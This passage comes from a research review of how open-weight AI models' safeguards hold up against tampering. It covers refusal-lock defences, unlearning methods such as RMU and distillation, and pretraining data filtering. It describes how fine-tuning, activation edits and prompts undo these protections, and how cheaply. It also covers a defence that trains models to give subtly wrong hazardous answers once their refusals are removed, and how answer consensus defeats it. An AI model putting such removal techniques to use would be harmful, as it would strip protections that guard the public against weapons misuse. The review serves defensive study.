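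Those figures count a request as successful if any of 96 altered versions of the model answered it. People who share altered models usually want a single file. With one version chosen in advance, 58 per cent of requests succeeded against SEAM. Only 6 per cent succeeded against TAR, almost the same as before the attack, but this rose to 30 and 40 per cent on two other sets of requests. TAR therefore gives some protection against the method behind many of the altered models on Hugging Face, although fine-tuning can still defeat it.

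Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that simulates the removal of refusals and can be combined with other defences. It lowered the success of these attacks by 10 to 20 per cent. Russinovich notes that in the same evaluation, 49 to 68 per cent of attempts still succeeded when the attack varied. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that surviving fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

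### Careless users and weak attackers

Qi and colleagues accept that a defence that fails against experts may still be useful, for instance if it stops a company from accidentally weakening a model. There is modest evidence for this. One of the five defended models in *TamperBench*, trained with a variant of circuit breakers called CRL, scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, and kept its general ability. It did no better than the undefended model against malicious attacks.

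Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. This resembles a company fine-tuning briefly on data it hasn't checked carefully. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this situation, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. A version of TAR reduced the score on a third model from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, the score reached at least 0.82 with each of these tuned defences.

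Although 100 harmless examples can undo representation noising, researchers had picked or written those examples because they erode refusals. Such a company's ordinary business documents would probably do less damage. But nobody can guarantee this for a particular set of documents, so a company that cares about refusals should test the model's refusals again after fine-tuning.

With a defence in place, someone trying to remove a model's refusals might no longer be certain to succeed. A person who tries only once before giving up could well fail against TAR. But most people that impatient would instead download a copy that someone else has altered, and Russinovich reports that such copies appear within days of almost every popular model's release.

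These defences therefore mainly help people who want to keep the safeguards. A company has little reason to give up 10 points of general accuracy to avoid an accident that it could detect with a test. A defence like CRL, which causes almost no loss of ability, is easier to justify.

### Letting the refusals go

In *Fool's Gold*, published in August 2026, Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals and tries to make the altered model's answers unreliable. The developer simulates the removal of refusals during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. While the simulated removal is active, training rewards the model for answering dangerous chemical and biological questions fluently and confidently but with one critical detail wrong. Separate losses keep the released model refusing as before and answering harmless questions normally.

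In a controlled experiment, Russinovich tested whether a model can learn behaviour that appears only after such an attack. He trained one version of a model to produce a harmless marker phrase while the simulated attack was switched on, and another to produce it under normal conditions. The first version produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of its answers before a real attack and 99.98 per cent afterwards. The second version's rate fell from 78 per cent to almost zero.

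Russinovich then applied the full defence to eight models, and seven met the criteria set in advance. After an attack removed their refusals, between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers to dangerous requests contained an error that, according to an AI judge, would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. Nothing in an answer shows whether it is wrong, and testing a procedure in a laboratory is slow and expensive.

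An attacker can get round this by asking the same question many times and looking for agreement among the answers. With 64 answers per question, this method reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the questions for one model, and considerably more for some others. An attacker who could also check every critical detail got a correct procedure for 41.7 per cent of the questions. The defence fails completely if an unprotected copy of the same model is already public, so it can only protect new releases. It does nothing against clever prompts, because the released model behaves just as it did before.

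False instructions can themselves be dangerous, since a wrong quantity or temperature might cause an explosion or release a toxic gas. Russinovich treats designing errors that fail safely as an unsolved problem. A researcher with a legitimate reason to remove the refusals would get the same false answers without warning, unless the developer disclosed the defence. Disclosure would not necessarily defeat the defence, because an attacker who knows that many answers are wrong still has to find out which.

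This approach conflicts less with what most communities want than a lock on refusals does. The errors are limited to a narrow set of chemical and biological questions, so people who alter a model to write horror stories or discuss politics would lose little and have no strong reason to work around it.

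## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

An attacker gains little by removing a model's refusals if the model no longer contains dangerous knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove such knowledge from a trained model. Researchers first developed it for privacy, to delete individual records, and later tried it on whole subjects such as weapons biology. It appeals to developers because retraining a large model without the unwanted documents is expensive. Most tested methods only hide the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one comes much closer to removal, but costs more than half as much as retraining.

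### A benchmark for dangerous knowledge

To measure unlearning, researchers needed questions about dangerous subjects that were safe to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. An early version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public dataset.

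The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of something more dangerous. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public set is a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive questions. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help, because helping also requires combining facts into a working plan.

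### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method now called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer collects two sets of text. For biology, the "forget" set consists of research papers on the benchmark's subjects, and the "retain" set comes from Wikipedia. Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

average over forget text of ‖h(θ, x) − c × u‖² + a × average over retain text of ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²

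Here h is the model's activations at one chosen layer for a text x, and θ₀ is the original weights. The developer picks a random direction u once and keeps it fixed, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term pulls the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second term, weighted by a, protects general ability, as a similar term does in TAR. Li and colleagues changed the weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, which kept the computing requirements low enough for a model with 34 billion parameters.

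When a model trained with RMU processes a hazardous prompt, its altered layers pass on noise instead of the usual activations, and the later layers cannot produce a sensible answer from it. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is very sensitive to keywords and distorts the activations for the rest of the prompt as soon as a hazardous concept appears. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) adds that the effect depends on how sensitive the later layers are to this noise. RMU does not alter those later layers, so any knowledge of biology stored in them remains in the model's weights.

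The first version of Li and colleagues' method steered activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. This lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. General accuracy fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

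Li and colleagues took two further results as signs that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts broke the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The search used one question from each of two subjects, and neither test changed the model's weights. The paper presents unlearning mainly as something a company does before serving a closed model, whose users cannot access the weights.

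### A test for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, or how much one reveals about the other.

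A relearning test can estimate how much knowledge remains in a model after unlearning. After the model has unlearned a set of unrelated facts, the tester trains it on four-fifths of them and asks about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model now gets the remaining questions right, the answers must have been in its weights. Retraining a model on the same facts used to test it can't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it again. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that retrained models could produce deleted keywords that were missing from the retraining text.

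Deeb and Roger applied the test to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. They tried RMU, a method that trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly (gradient difference), and one that trains it on random wrong answers. Each model relearned 628 questions and then answered 157 others. The result is a recovery rate:

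recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method and all three sets of facts, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. Guessing alone gives 25 per cent accuracy, so even a model that had lost all the facts would have a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for example, such a model would have a rate of 36 per cent, while a rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 62 per cent.

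Retraining recovered most of the unlearned dates even after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent.

The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people and then had it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, not far above chance. Some evaluations of unlearning use facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

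The relearning test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried one hard case, a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent. The test also can't be used for skills such as programming, because training on some examples teaches a model to do others.

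### How little retraining it takes

Che and colleagues measured how much effort it takes to undo unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3, saved versions at several stages of training, and attacked 65 models in all with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the methods.

| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
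|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Against six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the training text came from the collection the models were supposed to forget, so these attacks distinguish recovering hidden knowledge from teaching it again less clearly than Deeb and Roger's test does. But a model could hardly have learned that much biology in one step. TAR, which simulates attacks during training, held accuracy to 36 per cent, but the model had trouble writing fluently.

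A method's performance before tampering poorly predicted how well it withstood tampering. Circuit breakers and Erasure of Language Memory scored highest for removing biology knowledge without harming general ability, but tampering recovered more of that knowledge from both than from RMU. Tampering results were also a useful warning for closed models, because the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

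Attackers may not even need to train the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that altered only a model's activations. The attack restored accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7 per cent, about the same as the 64.4 per cent measured before unlearning.

Companies can also undo unlearning by accident. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a model treated with RMU quickly recovered the removed knowledge during its first training pass through a set of ordinary maths problems.

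### Starting again with a fresh student

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to behave as if it were ignorant does not make it ignorant. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

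The researchers repeated the copying with a student that started from random weights. Trained on the same outputs, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The starting weights explain the difference. A bilingual model can match the outputs by suppressing its Korean, and once they match, nothing in the training pushes it to remove the underlying knowledge. The new student has no Korean to suppress, and the outputs it copies give it almost nothing to learn Korean from.

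Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer with a finished model has no teacher that entirely lacks the unwanted knowledge, so Lee and colleagues made an approximate one by applying an ordinary unlearning method. This teacher still contained the knowledge but no longer showed it in its outputs, so little of it passed to the student. Distillation improved resistance with all three unlearning methods they tried. It worked less well when unlearning had damaged the teacher. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, for instance, RMU left a teacher that could answer only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems.

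A fresh student takes about as much training as a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + α × β × N

N is random noise, and β sets its size. The weights don't change when α is 0, and nothing of the old model remains when α and β are both 1. A larger α makes the lost knowledge harder to relearn, but the model needs more training to recover its other abilities.

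At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining took, and the developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data as wanted or unwanted. The attacks were fairly demanding, since each lasted 500 steps and the researchers reported whichever of ten learning rates worked best for the attacker.

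Those models had at most 300 million parameters, and UNDO worked less well on WMDP with Google's Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion. It made the unlearned model slower to relearn, but general accuracy fell by about five points, and some other methods achieved a trade-off that was at least as good. The researchers had to limit the damage to a mild level, with α at 0.25. At 0.6, the setting used to compare methods on the small models, Gemma's general accuracy fell to chance and did not recover.

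Lee and colleagues blame too little repair training. They used 300 million word fragments, equal to 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training text, and the training took around seven hours on one high-end processor. At the higher setting, the small models had needed repair training equal to 20 to 35 per cent of their original text. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion word fragments, more than a thousand times what they used. A large developer could afford to test whether that would work.

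*Can Native Safety Travel?* offers some separate support for distillation. A distilled student kept nearly all of its initial forgetting during the maths training that undid RMU. However, that training was harmless fine-tuning, a much weaker test than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

### Unlearning in layers

An approach that needs less compute keeps the original model but tries to suppress its unwanted knowledge with several mechanisms. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism, an "inhibitor", that suppresses all the unwanted facts, so training on any of them switches it off and brings back the rest.

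One way to create separate inhibitors is to divide the facts into groups, say A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training preserves B and C. It then unlearns A and B while training preserves C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C, so relearning B or C later should leave that stage's inhibitor intact.

The protection works mainly in one direction. Guessing would again give 25 per cent in these results for RMU on WMDP.

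| Group the attacker has | Group tested | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |

These attacks trained the model on multiple-choice questions. When Qian and colleagues trained it on ordinary text about group C instead, accuracy on group A reached 36 per cent with layering and 50 per cent without. Layering still helped, but less than it did against the multiple-choice attacks.

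An attacker who has material from the first group meets little resistance. With three groups, members of a community could divide up the only six combinations of one or two groups to try. Adding groups would create more combinations, but the model has to learn to tell every pair of groups apart, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Each stage also takes extra computing power and careful tuning.

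### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 are based on explanations of why relearning works. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. Its method, Minor Component Unlearning, also changes weaker patterns that retraining tends not to change. This led to markedly lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after a relearning attack.

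After retraining on 60 examples, a model with ordinary unlearning answered 63 per cent of the biology questions correctly, while one that also had BECON, a method from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), answered 36 per cent. The result is promising, but the attack was very small, about half the size of the largest ones Che and colleagues used.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a harder attack. It trains the model on four-fifths of the facts for 100 passes and tests it on the rest, much as Deeb and Roger did. The paper reports that its method is 30 times as robust as earlier ones on cybersecurity. However, this ratio can be large simply because the earlier methods kept so little of their effect after the attack.

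These results come from the methods' own developers, and outside tests have cast doubt on similar claims. One earlier method used sharpness-aware minimisation to make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. When Lee and colleagues tested it on their small models, its protection weakened considerably under longer attacks.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a different method that uses models made up of many sub-networks, or "experts", of which only a few process each word fragment. The developer moves the dangerous knowledge into particular experts and deletes those experts before delivering the model. If the developer fine-tunes the complete model before deleting them, most of what the model learns about the dangerous subject goes into those experts and is deleted too.

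An outsider receives only the reduced model and has to fine-tune it directly. When the researchers did this, the model's biology score ended up 9.6 to 20.2 points higher than when they fine-tuned the complete model and then deleted the experts. The method is therefore a better safeguard during the developer's own later training than after the model is published.

### What durability costs

RMU costs a developer very little, but 16 training steps can undo most of its effect. Distillation into a heavily damaged or fresh model lasts much longer, but it costs most of what a new model would. On computing costs alone, distillation is a poor trade for the developer, who might spend millions of dollars, while Casper and colleagues estimate that a long fine-tuning attack may cost only tens of dollars.

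Distillation looks better when the attacker has little good material. An attacker can use a few hundred related questions to recover hidden facts they never had, but must find and teach the model every fact that has been removed. The small-model experiments suggest that distillation can remove knowledge rather than hide it, but the WMDP results do not yet show this for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

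Unlearning a dangerous subject in a large model before distilling it is probably the best value for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, because it adds little extra cost. They would have to keep the large model private, because anyone who could download it could recover the hidden knowledge.

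## Does leaving knowledge out of the training data hold better?

If a developer filters a dangerous subject out of the training data, the model has nothing to unlearn afterwards. In tests on language models, filtering has withstood much more fine-tuning than refusal training or unlearning. Undoing it still takes little computing power, less than $100 worth in the cases researchers have priced. Most of the protection therefore depends on how hard the missing material is to find.

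### Keywords first, then a classifier

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The last 50 billion tokens included more scientific papers and more examples of questions and instructions. They trained one model on the full collection. For the others, they removed material related to biological threats and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

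To build the filter, the researchers had an AI model read about 15,000 papers on the subjects covered by WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge. The model listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and after pruning the list had 6,178 entries. A text search let through the 91.58 per cent of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then judged whether each remaining document was dangerous or merely about biology.

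The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42 per cent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in the final stage of training. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Running both the keyword search and the classifier on all the data added only 0.83 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

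In one labelled test set, the keyword list flagged 98 per cent of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were ones they wanted to remove. A strong filter therefore discards a good deal of harmless biology, and the researchers acknowledge that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

Filtering also helps only models that a developer has not yet trained. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining for the project, which is a small sum for a large company but a high price for a university group that wants to check the result.

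### Two ways of asking the same question

Guessing strategies can raise scores on multiple-choice tests. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for choosing at random. Three other language models got between 50 and 55 per cent right when given only the answer options. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

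Their second measure is a fill-in test, which gives the model the question without any options. A program places each of the four answers after the question in turn, calculates the probability the model assigns to the answer's words, and adjusts for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. Since the options never appear together, the model cannot compare them for clues.

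| Share of questions answered correctly | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable without the question | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Multiple choice, robust set | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in test, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. It still scored about ten points above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions, probably because some clues remained in the options. The first row of the table supports that explanation, since the filtered models did much better on questions that other models could guess. Some real knowledge may also have survived, and neither measure can rule that out.

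The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To test this, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 documents containing such questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

### Ten thousand steps

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them twice on a collection of 24,453 biology papers. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any earlier attack they could find on an open-weight language model with over a billion parameters. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pretraining. The test also favoured the attacker, because the researchers had drawn their keywords from the same collection, and some of the papers were the basis for WMDP's questions.

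Fine-tuning on harmless data did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations when a dangerous subject comes up, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, unless the documents contain it.

An attack of ten thousand fine-tuning steps is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes close to ten hours on a single high-end processor, or about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. By comparison, pretraining each model took more than 15,000 processor-hours. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning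 could almost certainly run thousands.

Its researchers expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble a useful dataset on a truly dangerous subject. They admit that nobody knows how much effort such a dataset takes or how well a model would learn from a poor one. Only the first attacker has to pay, since others can copy the dataset or the retrained model.

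The same team tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

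### Information in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, without changing the weights. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper and meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely closed this gap, because the model then failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract, as someone with a private copy of the weights can, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breakers.

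How much this helps an attacker depends on what the model does with the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can usually read it without a model. A model is more useful if it can search for itself, explain the jargon or combine findings from many papers. Questions that can be answered from a single abstract don't test those abilities, so the result shows that filtered models can use supplied facts, but not that they could plan a weapon from many papers.

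With a closed model, the same weakness can be an advantage. A company could filter the training data for the model it offers everyone, and connect that model to a database of sensitive research only for vetted biologists.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and it can miss dangerous sentences in documents that look harmless. Such scattered text can still teach a model, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. They either let the model read the medical tokens without training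 it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank placeholder.

They express the effect as a slowdown in training. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing power C makes a certain average error in predicting medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same error with only C₀. Then

slowdown = C ÷ C₀

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects.

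Undoing the filter can take less work than a slowdown of 7,000 suggests, because an attacker starts with a model that already has English, biology and general reasoning, and has to add only the medical knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. A model trained with token filtering needed 230,000 tokens.

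These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts needed to answer questions. These numbers also come from a much smaller model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that filtering generally holds for 10,000 steps.

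Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds active suppression to the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In simplified form,

θ(new) = θ + c × η × ∇L(θ)

where θ is the weights, L is the model's error on those documents, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, η is the ordinary step size, and c, set at 3 or 5, makes the suppression step larger. Ordinary training subtracts a term like this one to reduce the error.

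With suppression, the billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For a model one-ninth the size, suppression raised the number only threefold, so the method may work even better on larger models. Suppression had little effect on the model's error on general text but made it somewhat worse at biology questions. Someone with access to a medical library could still easily collect two million tokens of text.

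### Where filtering has done less

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the cut's effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

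This comparison tests the effect of halving the biology data, not of filtering out hazardous text, and the two models may differ in other ways too. Half of a large collection can easily contain most of the same facts. Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in the result, since an attacker may not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology text. That would not be very reassuring if the reason is that the model has already learned most of the material.

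Outsiders can't settle the question because developers publish little about their filters. *Deep Ignorance* lists several companies that mention filtering for harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive", partly because of competition and worries about copyright.

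Anthropic has published more about its own experiments. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. The company describes this as a reduction of a third, because it counts only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing:

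(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring that knowledge back.

However, they found that a filter can perform better in testing than in use. They compared six ways of spotting harmful text on AI-written test documents. The best was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole collection. When they used a prompted model to double-check documents flagged by a cheaper classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Real web pages may have differed too much from the AI-written documents.

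### Biological models and public data

Some of the clearest failures involve models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. Scientists use them to predict how proteins and genes behave, and their developers usually publish the weights. Developers removed sequences from many viruses from the training data of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the sequences of a virus species that was not in the fine-tuning data as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The improvement carried over much less to more distantly related viruses. In one case, 2,000 steps did not significantly improve predictions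 for a genus left out of the fine-tuning data.

They also tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations in viral proteins by their effects. The correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning, close to the level of a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Even without fine-tuning, a simple statistical model could make useful predictions from Evo 2's activations. This suggests that Evo 2 had still learned some of the ability the filter seemed to remove, because viruses have much in common with the organisms that remained in the data.

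Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues avoided that problem by training filtered and unfiltered protein models at five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Before any attack, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, though a single family of viruses accounted for most of it. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

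Undoing the filter did take more training as models got larger, starting from almost none for the smallest. If that continued, it could take a great deal for much larger models. Glarou and Jaggi saw no such rise with filtering alone. Their largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than their smallest. Rathi and Radford agree with Maiwald and colleagues that filtering takes more away from a larger model, but it remains unclear whether what it takes away is also harder to restore.

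The estimated computing cost of undoing the filters is less than $100 both here and in *Deep Ignorance*, so the results conflict less than they first seem to. The main difference is that viral sequences are available in public databases, already in the form the models read, whereas an attacker who wants a chatbot to give expert advice on weapons has to find, select and check documents. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need support from controls on the data or the models. They also found that leaving out a particular group of viruses mostly affected the models' performance on that group, so restricting the data on a few dangerous viruses could work without damaging research on the rest.

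### Why facts are easier to filter than attitudes

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harm. Two other teams trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then gave them ordinary safety training. Certain prompts broke these models' safeguards more easily than those of models that had seen the harmful text. Both teams suspected that a model has to learn what bad behaviour is to avoid it.

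*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering training data can durably keep precise knowledge out of a model, but not propensities such as rudeness or readiness to comply. A model can insult someone with words it learned from harmless text, and a few examples in a prompt can show it how. It cannot work out an unusual laboratory technique that way if only a few documents describe the technique. As evidence, the paper reports that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make a model from one of the other teams more resistant to fine-tuning.

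Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medicine filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A developer can therefore filter a subject out of the training data and also train the model to refuse questions about it.

Knowledge of cyberattacks is harder to filter out. None of these filtering studies tried to remove hacking ability, and Wallace and colleagues describe a filter for weapons knowledge in gpt-oss but none for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of memory, networks and code as repairing it. A keyword list strict enough to catch lessons in hacking would also remove security advice, bug reports and much ordinary documentation. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering for weapons did most of its damage to harmless chemistry and biology. Overly strict filtering for hacking could do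 the same to programming, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

Models can also regain skills from related material. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it also improved on viral ones, closing 63 per cent of the gap with an unfiltered model without this extra training. Programming and hacking probably overlap at least as much. A developer could leave out descriptions of particular software flaws, but a capable model could look those up or find new ones.

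### Stable Diffusion and the users who objected

Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, shows how users can respond when a developer leaves out something they want. Version 1 came out in mid-2022. Boykis (2022) notes that earlier image models, such as DALL-E and Midjourney, ran behind websites, so users couldn't inspect the code. Stable Diffusion was public, and anyone could run it at home.

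Version 1 came with a safety checker, a separate program that looked for sexual content in finished pictures. As with any filter outside the model, users could avoid it by running the model without it. Some had good reasons to do so. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) left the checker out of its experiments because it flagged too many harmless images, although the paper considered it suitable for warning users.

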